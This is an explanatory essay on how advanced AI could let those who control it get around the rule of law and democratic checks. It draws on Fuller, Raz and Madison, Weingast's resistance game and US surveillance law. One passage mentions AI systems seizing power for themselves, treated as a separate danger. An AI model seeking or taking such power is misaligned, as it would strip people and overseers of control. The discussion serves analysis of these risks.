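# The rule of law and democratic checks when AI concentrates power

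## The rule of law, democratic checks and the argument that AI weakens them

The rule of law is the principle that those who govern must act under general, public and stable laws that independent courts can enforce against them. Constitutional democracies add written rights, such as free speech or protection from arbitrary arrest, and rely on courts, legislatures and electorates to check the government. Some scholars argue that advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work of officials, analysts and other skilled staff, could free whoever controls it from these constraints even if no law or right is repealed. They worry about power concentration, in which a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share.

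Much of the argument depends on how much of the restraint on governments came from law and how much came from the difficulty of ruling people against their will.

### What the rule of law requires

The rule of law is an old ideal. Aristotle weighed rule by the best man against rule by the best laws, and in 1689 John Locke contrasted "established standing Laws" with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, last substantively revised in June 2026), the basic requirement is that people in authority exercise power within a framework of public norms rather than on their own preferences, and that both ruler and ruled are subject to the law. There is much disagreement about what else the ideal requires.

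The best-known list of requirements for the rule of law comes from *The Morality of Law* (1964) by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who derived eight principles from "Eight Ways to Fail to Make Law". Rules should be general, public, prospective (no punishing people under laws passed afterwards), clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable. The eighth principle, congruence, is that officials must act as the declared rules require. In a passage quoted in *Law, the Rule of Law, Goodness-Fixing Kinds* (2023), Fuller wrote that total failure on any one principle leaves "something that is not properly called a legal system". His view rested on an idea of reciprocity, in which citizens obey and the government judges them by the rules it has announced.

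Joseph Raz, the other standard reference, worked with a similar list but claimed less for the rule of law. In a 1977 essay, he compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which helps the knife cut whatever its owner wants to cut. He argued that a legal system could have this virtue and still be undemocratic and unjust. Raz also thought it mostly a negative virtue, one that limits dangers the law itself creates. He revised his account in 2019, as a review in Jotwell describes, but still treated the rule of law as distinct from democracy and human rights.

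Fuller's followers reply that legality restrains tyrants a little. Fuller noticed that even vicious regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. The claim is tentative and many philosophers reject it, with apartheid South Africa as the usual counterexample. But if law restrains rulers partly by making them write down and publish ugly policies, any way to get the same result without new legal text removes that part of the restraint.

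Fuller and Raz both hold *thin* versions of the rule of law, which concern how officials make and apply law. Most *thick* versions add human rights, and some add democratic institutions such as the vote. Tom Bingham, a senior British judge, argued for a thick version because he thought a state that savagely persecutes part of its people cannot be observing the rule of law, even if the persecution is organised by detailed and duly enacted statutes. Raz objected that thick versions pack a complete social philosophy into one phrase, which is then no use for telling one failing from another.

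Jeremy Waldron argues that lists like Fuller's need a second list, of procedures: a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, and the chance to confront the evidence. The lawyers for the detainees at Guantánamo Bay, for example, wanted a hearing rather than better-drafted statutes. Both camps can accept Waldron's addition.

A definition that combines general, public and stable laws with independent courts is therefore thin, though it includes some of Waldron's procedural elements. Leaving out rights and elections is useful because it lets one ask whether courts could keep enforcing the law correctly while rights and elections stop mattering. This could happen under "rule by law", in which the state uses law to control its citizens but prevents anyone from using law to control the state. Scholars often describe modern China this way.

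### How a right fails

A formal right is a protection written into a constitution, statute or treaty, whether or not anyone honours it. A democratic check is any person or institution that can block, punish or remove a power holder and is outside that power holder's control. By this definition, a court whose judges the president can dismiss at will is not a check on the president.

A right can fail through open breach, repeal or reinterpretation. Open breach occurred in Turkey, where lower courts refused to release two journalists, Mehmet Altan and Şahin Alpay, after the Constitutional Court held in January 2018 that their detention violated their rights. China repealed the right to strike by leaving it out of its 1982 constitution, though the 1978 constitution had included it. Reinterpretation leaves the text in place, but judges or officials change its meaning. The Fourteenth Amendment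 to the US constitution forbids states to abridge the "privileges or immunities" of citizens, but in 1873 the Supreme Court read those words so narrowly that they have protected very little since.

The remaining way is the workaround, which defeats the purpose of a right or check while leaving its text in force, often without clearly breaking it. Mark Tushnet's *Constitutional Workarounds* (2009) described the constitutional version, in which politicians blocked by one clause use other clauses to reach the same goal. *Workarounds in American Public Law* (Farber, Gould and Stephenson, 2025) gives a fuller, three-part definition. An actor adopts a workaround because some obstacle blocks the usual route to a goal. The workaround looks formally legal, or somebody can at least argue in good faith that it is. And it uses a power or procedure in a way that clashes with the natural understanding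 of its purpose.

Their plainest example is the "shell bill". The US constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House of Representatives, so the Senate takes a bill that started there and replaces the entire text with its own tax provisions. Hardly anyone objects to this. Farber, Gould and Stephenson think a workaround is usually welcome when the obstacle it avoids does more harm than good. By that test, workarounds of rights are much harder to justify, because the obstacle they avoid is the protection itself.

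There are at least four ways to get around a right, and the history of the Fifteenth Amendment shows all four. The amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids the federal government and the states to deny anyone the vote because of race.

One kind is doing what the text does not cover. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to pay a poll tax and to read a passage of that constitution or explain it to an official's satisfaction. Neither requirement mentioned race, and in 1898 the Supreme Court found that neither discriminated on its face.

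Another way to get around a right is to act through someone it does not bind. The Fifteenth Amendment restrains governments, so the Democratic Party in Texas barred black voters from its primary by acting as a private association. In practice, that primary decided who would hold office. The Supreme Court accepted the arrangement in 1935 and reversed itself in 1944. A government agency similarly relies on a right not binding private parties when it buys people's records from a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal records) that it would need a warrant to seize.

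Power holders can also act before anyone can enforce the right. The party's ban was Texas's third attempt. The Supreme Court struck down a state law in 1927, and the legislature promptly passed a replacement, which the Court struck down in 1932. Each measure stayed in effect until the lawsuit against it was decided, and nobody reran the elections held in the meantime. Some conduct of this kind turns out to have been illegal all along, which is why the definition needs the words "often without clearly breaking it".

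The last kind removes the people enforcement relied on. In 1894, Congress left the Fifteenth Amendment in place but repealed the statutes that had put federal supervisors at polling places.

Farber, Gould and Stephenson admit that the boundaries of their definition are blurry. Once a court has approved a workaround, as happened in 1935, it is hard to distinguish from a reinterpretation. Congress closed most of these routes with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, ninety-five years after ratification. Until then, keeping black southerners from voting took a great many willing people, including registrars, party officials, sheriffs and legislators.

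### The argument in four premises

The argument about AI starts from that need for willing people. It runs as follows.

1. Rights and checks have held partly because power was costly to use and needed many people.
2. AI lowers the cost and the number of people needed.
3. Existing law does not make up the difference.
4. Those who control AI can therefore escape checks that remain on paper.

**Exercising power has taken money, time and many people.** Practical limits on power come from cost, manpower, time or the need for cooperation, rather than from legal rules. Stead and Hobbs describe two such limits in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Heads of state have needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Ordinary people have had leverage over their rulers, who needed their labour, military service and cooperation.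 In *Superintelligence and Law*, Noam Kolt (2026) adds that enforcement is also limited, because human officials can detect and punish only some breaches of any law.

The word "partly" makes this premise easy to accept and hard to test, and there are rival theories of why written rights restrain governments. It would count against the premise if governments respected rights just as well where coercion is cheap and rulers need few helpers as where coercion is expensive. A good number of cases in which a leader had the money and manpower to override a right, but a court order alone stopped them, would also count against it.

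AI lowers the cost of large undertakings and the number of people they need. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs an undertaking on that scale has to persuade many people that it is good, or at least tolerable. An AI workforce would remove that need. Kolt adds that AI agents could make possible "perfect enforcement", the detection and punishment of nearly every breach of a law, which no police force has ever had the staff to attempt.

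This argument could be wrong if AI systems needed so many human supervisors, technicians and people on the ground that the headcount barely fell. A more interesting objection is that AI makes power easier to check as well as easier to use. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes this kind of argument about the US Congress. Legislative staff could use AI to question the whole record behind a new regulation in plain English, asking which assumptions drive a cost estimate or what alternatives the agency passed over, and a system could alert a legislator when an agency stretches a statutory term. If oversight became easier at the same rate as the activity it oversees, the balance between them would stay roughly the same.

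AI could reduce the work needed both to use executive power and to oversee it. An executive that wants to do more with fewer people can start immediately, but AI helps oversight only if Congress wants to oversee. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* acknowledges this condition and concedes that AI cannot cure the legislature's political dysfunctions. The argument that AI weakens democratic checks therefore depends on power becoming easier to use faster than it becomes easier to check, and nobody has measured whether this is happening.

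The evidence is mixed on the premise that **existing law does not make up for the checks AI weakens**. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, collects several of the cases in JURIST's *How AI Systems Threaten to Erode the Rule of Law*. The English Court of Appeal, in a case against South Wales Police, and the European Court of Human Rights, in *Glukhin v Russia*, both ruled against the use of facial recognition and found the legal framework behind it badly deficient. These rulings are evidence against the premise, but the *Glukhin* judgment came in July 2023, nearly ten months after Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

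In *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected a defendant's complaint that he could not test the accuracy of a commercial risk-scoring tool because its workings were a trade secret. The Hague District Court stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud, but acknowledged that it lacked the information to answer several legal questions about the system. A Council of Europe treaty concluded in September 2024 requires its parties to adopt measures against the use of AI to undermine judicial independence, the separation of powers or access to justice. Critics say it leaves each state too free to decide which systems to ban.

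How judges read law also affects how they treat workarounds. Farber, Gould and Stephenson argue that "workaround" is an empty category to a strict formalist, because a manoeuvre either fits the text or does not. Judges who read rules in the light of their purposes should start out suspicious of workarounds. Samaha (2025), in *Workarounds in Law*, warns that this pattern may reverse if the people who design legal rules do not much mind workarounds. American courts have gone both ways. The Supreme Court blocked a federal vaccine-or-test rule that one justice called a "work-around", but it has let Congress use its spending power to get past limits on its other powers.

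Refuting the premise would require evidence that courts and legislatures routinely close off new AI-assisted workarounds, and do so soon enough to help the people affected. A few successes or failures would not settle the question.

**Those who control AI can escape the checks.** This conclusion can be false even if every earlier step in the argument is true. 80,000 Hours, which takes the danger very seriously, grants that people who are powerful today will fight to stay powerful, and that having excellent AI is not enough to put someone in charge of an institution. Competition might also give rivals equally good systems, so that they check one another. The conclusion further assumes that AI systems obey their controllers. That assumption would fail for law-following AI, which would be designed to refuse unlawful orders even from its own principals, though such AI would do less to prevent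 a workaround that is arguably lawful. Evidence against the conclusion would be a case in which voters, rivals or staff blocked or removed a leader or company that had capable AI and faced weak legal limits.

The conclusion is also more modest than some of the related literature. Stead and Hobbs define *extreme* AI-driven power concentration as severe disempowerment of a majority of people, in a form that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The four premises do not depend on anything so drastic. A police force that can follow everyone in a city, under a constitution that forbids unreasonable searches, would already be an example of the problem.

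### Neighbouring worries

Some writers have a different concern, that AI will damage law itself. Kolt finds several of Fuller's principles at risk. AI systems might produce rules too quickly for anyone to know the current law, reason in ways people cannot follow, or set standards of care no human could meet. In *From rule of law to rule of algorithm*, Kingsmith (2026) argues that generative AI is replacing transparent legal processes with opaque ones. These failures would violate Fuller's principles, but a successful workaround might not, because the rules stay general, public, clear and stable, and officials can claim with some plausibility to be following them.

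The argument is also separate from the fear that AI systems will seize power for themselves. It concerns systems that work as intended and follow people's orders. Kolt likewise distinguishes legal power passing to the humans who control AI agents from the agents escaping human control. The two dangers partly overlap, since an army of machines that could take over a state for its own ends could also do so for a general. But completely solving the problem of AI systems seizing power for themselves would not reduce the danger of people using them to concentrate power.

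## Why written rights restrain governments

The premise that rights have held partly because power was hard to use goes back to an old doubt about what written rights can do by themselves. James Madison, who drafted much of the US constitution and later its Bill of Rights, held that doubt for years. In October 1788 he complained to Thomas Jefferson that Virginia's legislators had ignored the state's bill of rights whenever it conflicted with popular feeling, and that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated these "parchment barriers". He had used the same phrase that February in *Federalist* No. 48, where he argued that a constitution could not keep the branches of government apart just by describing the boundaries between them.

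In *Federalist* No. 51, James Madison proposed giving the people who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. The means include the veto, control of public money, impeachment and life tenure for judges. The motive is ambition. A senator who enjoys power will fight a president who takes the Senate's powers, whatever the senator thinks of the constitution. On this view, a written constitution restrains a government by giving legal powers to people who already have reasons to resist it.

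The weak part of the separation of powers has turned out to be politicians' motive to defend their own branch. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that once national parties formed, American politicians tied their ambitions more to their party than to their branch. When the president's party controls Congress, legislators keep all their powers to resist the president but often have little wish to use them.

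Madison also came to think better of written rights. In the same letter to Jefferson, he allowed that they might gradually become part of national sentiment. He added that if a government ever turned on its people, a bill of rights would be "a good ground for an appeal to the sense of the community". This second argument is close to the main modern theory of why constitutional limits hold.

### Picking off one group at a time

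Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. He assumed that officials respect limits only when it is in their interest, and argued that it is in their interest when they expect citizens to resist together if they overstep. To resist together, citizens have to agree on what counts as overstepping. A ruler who closes a newspaper has little to fear if half the country is outraged and the other half thinks the closure was overdue.

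A written right specifies in advance which acts are violations, so each citizen can expect others to react to the same acts. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) think of law mainly as a shared public classification of conduct, which ordinary people can use to decide whom to punish or stop cooperating with. They object to the common practice of equating law with a stable government that can enforce its rules. Their account gives a second reason for Fuller's demand that rules be public and clear, since people cannot act together to enforce a rule that is secret or hopelessly vague.

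A ruler need not attack everyone, which makes the ruler harder to restrain. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, built a version of Weingast's game for laboratory experiments, and its payoffs illustrate the problem. A ruler faces two groups, A and B. A group that is attacked loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3 because half of what the ruler confiscates is wasted. A ruler who attacks only one group gives 1 of those 3 units to the other group to buy its support. An attack fails only if both groups resist. A group that resists also loses a further amount, assumed here to be 1, whether or not the attack fails. Compared with no attack, the players gain or lose the following amounts.

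| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler attacks both, nobody resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Ruler attacks both, only A resists | +6 | −7 | −6 |
| Ruler attacks both, both resist | loses power | −1 | −1 |
| Ruler attacks A, nobody resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Ruler attacks A, only A resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Ruler attacks A, only B resists | +2 | −6 | 0 |
| Ruler attacks A, both resist | loses power | −1 | −1 |

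Suppose the ruler attacks both groups. If A expects B to resist, A should resist too, since losing 1 is better than losing 6. If A expects B to do nothing, resisting would only raise A's loss from 6 to 7. So either both resist or neither does, depending on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A well-known written right can make both groups more likely to resist.

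An attack on A alone is much harder to stop. B gains 1 by standing aside. If A resists and B joins in, B ends up at −1, and if B resists alone, it loses its 1 unit without stopping the attack. B therefore does better by standing aside whatever A does. A expects this, so it does not resist either. The ruler gains 2 without risk, compared with 6 from an unopposed attack on both groups. If the players meet only once, respecting everybody's rights is not an equilibrium, because the ruler can always do better by attacking one group.

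Madison's complaint about the states fits this pattern, since the majority there usually stood by or shared the gains. The disenfranchisement of black southerners also fits, since white voters mostly tolerated or welcomed it.

Weingast's solution is to repeat the game, because B may then defend A today so that A will defend B later. Suppose that if B ever stands aside, cooperation collapses for good and the ruler attacks both groups in every later round. B can resist and lose 1 now, or stand aside, gain 1 now and lose 6 in every later round. With these payoffs, B should resist as long as it values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before, which does not take much patience. Unfortunately, the repeated game also has equilibria in which the ruler preys on A forever, and patience alone does not let the groups escape them.

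Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II attacked the Whigs, partly by forcing new charters on the towns that elected them. The Tories gained from this and went along. His successor, James II, then attacked the Tories too. With both parties under attack, leading members of each invited William of Orange to intervene in 1688, and the settlement that followed listed acts that no king was to commit again. Weingast (2005) returned to this case in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* as an example of how constitutions often form out of crises. Before the crisis, the two parties had no common grievance and had not agreed on a list of forbidden acts.

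Cason and Mui were less confident about repetition, because a ruler can use it too, by threatening to make any group that defends its neighbour the next victim. Leaders in their experiments did target beneficiaries who had challenged them. Leaders divided and conquered less often in repeated play than in single encounters, but they still did so at least half the time. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) found the same rates of attack and resistance when each player was a group of people.

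Two changes to the experiment did help. In one version, the experimenters reshuffled the labels A and B every round, so the leader could not tell which player had resisted. Players who profited from an attack then became significantly more likely to resist it. In other versions, the players could privately signal to each other whether they meant to resist, and leaders attacked much less often. These signals coordinated resistance better than the record of past resistance did. A laboratory leader cannot arrest anybody, so the exact rates mean little elsewhere. But resistance depended on anonymity towards the leader and on private communication, and cheap surveillance would reduce both.

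The theory also explains why workarounds are so useful to a ruler. A workaround leaves people arguing about whether a violation has happened, which is the one thing they need to agree on. The Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. It passed with the two-thirds majority that the Weimar constitution required for amendments, though the Nazis had already arrested or driven out the Communist deputies. The steps that followed came one at a time and mostly in legal form, so civil servants and opposition politicians never faced an obvious moment when obeying the law meant disobeying the government.

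Self-enforcing limits on government are rare. In an abstract included in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, Sonia Mittal and Weingast report that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts sixteen years. Bandeira (2024) points out that a constitution's enforcers have interests of their own, so a leader can bribe or threaten them.

The game also assumes that joint resistance always works, because the ruler cannot govern against everyone. Suppose instead that the ruler survives joint resistance with probability *p*, and that a ruler who is removed loses 6, the same amount the ruler would gain from an unopposed attack on both groups. On average, attacking both groups then benefits the ruler once *p* is above one half. The groups should keep resisting together until *p* reaches five sixths, beyond which they lose more by resisting than they can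 expect to save. As *p* rises, the ruler first attacks people who fight back and later attacks people who have given up, even if the written right remains just as clear and citizens still agree on what it means.

This is the simplest form of the premise about practical limits. In real life, *p* depends mostly on how many people a ruler needs, because soldiers, officials and workers are also citizens and belong to one group or the other.

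### Rights with organisations behind them

If Weingast is right, constitutional rights should work better where somebody has already solved the coordination problem. The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested a version of this idea in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). They distinguished organisational rights from individual ones. People exercise organisational rights, such as the rights to form political parties, join unions and practise a religion, largely through organisations. They can exercise individual rights, such as free expression and free movement, on their own.

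They reasoned that a union or a church has members, money, lawyers and leaders who can declare that the government has crossed a line. It also has a permanent interest in the right, because it cannot exist for long without that right. Someone the police have detained for a remark in a café may have none of these advantages.

Chilton and Versteeg compared what the world's constitutions promised over about thirty years with what governments did, using scores that other researchers had assigned to each country from annual human rights reports. Because countries choose their constitutions, better behavior after a country adopts a clause may not be due to the clause. A country that has just become democratic, for example, may adopt a free speech clause and stop jailing journalists for the same underlying reason. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to address this problem. In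 a related study of torture bans, published in 2015, they used countries' other constitutional commitments to find comparable cases, on the theory that these commitments show how readily a country makes such promises.

Organisational rights were associated with better government behaviour, but individual rights were not. Chilton and Versteeg's study of torture found no evidence that constitutional bans had reduced it by any meaningful amount, even though more and more constitutions contained one. Their paper *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* (2018) also found little sign that independent courts with the power of judicial review reliably closed the gap between the rights constitutions promise and how governments behave.

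The 2020 book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* compares organisational rights to speed bumps, which slow repression down. It does not conclude that organisations can stop a determined government. In Russia, for example, the constitution guarantees freedom of religion, and the Jehovah's Witnesses were well organised and experienced in court. They fought the authorities for years, until the Supreme Court banned them as extremists in 2017.

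Written individual rights may still restrain some governments, despite the null result. Nearly every constitution now promises free expression, so there are few countries without the promise to compare against. A worldwide average can also hide an effect in particular countries. Individual and organisational rights also overlap, because newspapers and civil liberties groups defend free expression as part of their work. An individual right backed by a good organisation may therefore behave like an organisational one.

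More importantly for the argument about AI, a finding that the text of a right makes little difference does not explain why some governments respect free speech and others do not. Possible explanations include practical limits, political competition, wealth, and the habits and beliefs of officials, and Chilton and Versteeg's results cannot separate them.

### "Practical, not constitutional"

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, claimed in an October 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, that the real constraint on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional" (Rozenshtein 2025).

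Rozenshtein had in mind the president's control over the executive branch. Under the "unitary executive" theory, which has gained ground at the US Supreme Court, the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein argues that disputes over this theory have mattered less than they seem to, because no president could direct everyone anyway. The federal government has nearly 3 million employees and about 400 agencies. He estimates that even the most studious president can hold views on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and has to leave the rest to officials. Those officials can delay an order, misread it, quietly resist it or never learn what the president wanted. In 1952, Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and find that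 nothing happened.

Rozenshtein draws partly on his experience as a junior lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division. He says civil servants there have enormous autonomy, more because nobody can closely govern millions of people than because of any formal authority. He expects AI to change this and describes five ways it could enlarge a president's power, including permanent emergencies and automated enforcement.

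The account of the bureaucracy is convincing, but "always" goes too far. Rozenshtein's own lecture cites exceptions, including *Youngstown*, *Hamdi* and *Boumediene*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against presidents who claimed wartime or security powers. He also credits the reforms that followed the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies, with really constraining executive surveillance. And he tells law students that lawyers have been the constraint when constitutional government was under threat.

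Practical and legal limits are also harder to separate than his phrase suggests, because some of what looks like practical friction is an indirect effect of law. A civil servant can stall partly because statutes make it difficult to fire her for it. Information stays in separate agencies partly because privacy law keeps it there. If a government repealed those laws, it would have just as many staff, but they would be much more obedient.

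Friction also gives little protection to a group the government really wants to harm. It makes abuses harder to carry out, so it tends to stop the ones a government wants only mildly. In 1942 the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from the West Coast to camps. The removal required soldiers, trains, guards and a great deal of paperwork, and the government arranged it all within months. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in *Korematsu* in 1944. The victims were a small and unpopular minority, and some of their neighbours profited from the farms they left behind, much as one would expect from the two-group game.

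### Obeying when disobedience would be cheap

Many lawyers think Rozenshtein's phrase leaves out the most ordinary reason officials follow the law, which is that they believe they should. Judges have no troops to enforce their orders, so if officials obeyed only because disobedience was difficult, we would expect governments to ignore courts far more often than they do.

Leaders have sometimes obeyed courts that ruled against them on important matters. Truman seized most of America's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. When the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown* that June, he returned them the same day, and the strike went ahead. In 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term. Uribe was very popular, had the army's support and would probably have won, but he accepted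 the decision and left office. In September 2019, the UK Supreme Court held that Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament was unlawful, and members returned the next day.

Other leaders have resisted court rulings against them. In June 1975 an Indian high court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and voided her election to parliament. Less than two weeks later, her government declared a state of emergency and began arresting her opponents. Parliament then rewrote the election law so that her conviction no longer counted.

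Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president, and that legal limits do little. On their reading, Truman gave way because defiance would have hurt him politically more than keeping the mills would have helped him. Pildes replied in *Law and the President* (2012) that legal and political limits are hard to separate, since the public punishes a president more heavily for conduct it regards as illegal. Weingast's model supports Pildes, because a court ruling that a president has broken the law is the kind of public signal that helps people who disagree about policy to act together.

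Each of these leaders needed other people's help to defy the court, so none of the cases quite shows a court order stopping a leader by itself. Uribe could not have held a referendum without election officials willing to run it, and Truman could not have kept the mills for long without managers willing to take his government's instructions. To test whether law binds on its own, we would need a leader who could defy a court without anyone's help, and there have been almost no such leaders. This makes the premise about practical limits hard to refute, but it also means its supporters have never seen the situation they are warning about.

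Secret programmes come closer to a fair test of whether professional duty alone can restrain a government, because they involve few people and the public cannot punish what it does not know about. In March 2004 the leaders of the US Justice Department refused to certify that part of a secret surveillance programme was lawful. President George W. Bush renewed it without their signature, then agreed to change it after the acting attorney general, the director of the FBI and others prepared to resign. Their sense of professional duty clearly mattered, since staying quiet would have been easier for them all. But it was not a dependable safeguard, because the programme had run for more than two years with the same department's legal approval, and duty prevailed in 2004 because the president needed the officials who were ready to resign.

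It therefore matters whose sense of duty restrains a leader. AI does not weaken a leader's own belief in obeying courts. But if only the lawyers, officials and soldiers around the leader hold that belief, the restraint lasts only as long as the leader needs them. Fear of prosecution, a more selfish motive, has the same limit. An official who expects the next government to be lawful has good reason to refuse an illegal order, but the refusal matters only if somebody has to carry the order out. So even if norms explain most of the good behaviour of past governments, much of their force may have depended on leaders needing other people's cooperation.

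### The rights most exposed

A right depends heavily on practical limits when people hold it individually, violations are hard to see, and the main obstacle to violating it has been the expense. Privacy meets all three conditions. Victims of secret surveillance do not know they are being watched, so they cannot organise, and the rest of the public notices no loss. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case about GPS tracking that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Few investigations justified the staff needed to follow someone for a month, so few people had to worry about it.

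Protection from selective or excessive prosecution also depends on a practical limit, since officials have never had the staff to pursue most offences. People often have no written right against the enforcement of a valid law, so when staffing no longer limits prosecution, they may have no other protection.

Free expression and peaceful assembly are somewhat less exposed, because violations are more public and the press has a strong interest in defending these rights. But crowds have always protected their members partly by being too large for individuals to be identified, and a protester without an organisation depends on that anonymity more than on the constitution. The ban on torture has depended on the difficulty of finding people willing to torture. That difficulty has seldom been enough to prevent torture, and Chilton and Versteeg's results suggest that writing the ban into a constitution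 has not made up for this.

Minorities are more exposed than majorities to violations of each of these rights. A measure that harms everyone gives everyone a reason to object. Anything that lets a government single out one group precisely, using few resources and without disturbing anyone else, brings real politics closer to the version of the game in which B stands aside.

Fixed election dates and term limits depend least on practical limits, at least when the violation is open. If a president cancels an election or stays past the last permitted day, everyone knows the rule and the date it was broken, and there are parties to object. This may be why leaders who want to stay in office usually get a court or a referendum to reinterpret the limit first.

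The rights of parties, churches and unions also look fairly safe by this test, and the cross-country evidence is best for these rights. But governments are reluctant to attack unions partly because union members can stop work, and that protection would weaken if the economy no longer needed their labour. Churches and parties depend less on their members' labour, but they still need to meet, raise money and recruit. A government that could easily monitor and disrupt these activities could weaken them without a ban.

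## Surveillance that needs no warrant

Americans' privacy has depended on the cost of surveillance, partly because the Constitution protects less privacy than its wording suggests. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. Police generally need a warrant before they search for evidence of a crime, so someone outside the police reviews the search first. They must persuade a judge or magistrate that they have probable cause, meaning good reason to expect to find the evidence, and the warrant must describe the place they may search and the things they may take.

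All of this applies only if the government carries out a "search", and courts define that word more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. An agency that can learn what it wants without a search in the legal sense needs no warrant. This is the clearest case of getting around a right by doing something its text does not cover.

### Records in other people's hands

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally cannot claim Fourth Amendment protection for information they have given to someone else. The rule comes from two Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Miller* (1976), which involved bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which involved phone records. In the second case, police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a woman in Baltimore in 1976 and then making threatening phone calls to her. Without a warrant, they had the phone company record the numbers he dialled from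 home, and one of them was hers. The Court held that recording the numbers was not a search, because Smith had voluntarily given them to the phone company by dialling them.

The doctrine did limited damage while companies knew little about their customers. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) point out in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that the doctrine, taken literally today, would let police read anyone's email without a warrant because a provider stores it. Statutes and lower courts prevented that result. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made a large exception, ruling that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location records from the phone company.

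Agencies can still buy location records. Many phone apps record their users' movements and sell the data to brokers, who resell it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought commercially. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has argued that its purchases raise no constitutional problem because the records carry advertising IDs instead of phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose call this argument spurious, since a buyer can work out whose ID it is.

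The Fourth Amendment does not bind private companies, and an agency that buys records from them can also argue that a purchase is not a search.

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government because it has powers that private buyers lack, such as the power to arrest people. This weakens the best defence of the practice, which is that anyone can buy these files, so it seems odd to forbid the FBI to buy what a marketing firm or a foreign government can. And although the files are for sale, someone who installed a flashlight app did not choose, in any meaningful sense, to publish a record of their movements.

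Buying data also lets agencies get around statutes. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) notes that Congress banned the bulk collection of domestic records under foreign intelligence law in 2015, but that agencies can now buy bulk records from brokers instead. Scott cites a *New York Times* report that the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's AI on commercial bulk data about Americans, including their locations and web browsing, but the company refused.

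### Searching messages the government already has

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time but does not approve individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

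Agencies may not target Americans under this law. But when a target writes to someone in Chicago, the agency collects that message. The FBI can then search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Critics call this a backdoor search, because the government would have needed a warrant to collect that person's messages directly.

Defenders reply that the government may read what it lawfully holds. CSIS's *Section 702* compares the practice to the FBI looking at a tax return that the IRS already has, and notes that the surveillance court has held four times that the practice is not a separate Fourth Amendment event. The tax comparison is weak because people knowingly send their tax returns to the government.

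One ordinary court has ruled the other way. Police arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident, in 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey, and prosecutors charged him with attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence derived from Section 702. *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the collection but considered searching the stored data for an American a separate intrusion that had to be reasonable in itself. The court compared such searches to a "general warrant", the open-ended kind that the amendment's framers most wanted to prevent. In a ruling made public in early 2025, the trial court then became the first to hold that these searches presumptively need a warrant. It let the evidence stand because the agents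 had relied on the law in good faith, and the case was on appeal again in March 2026.

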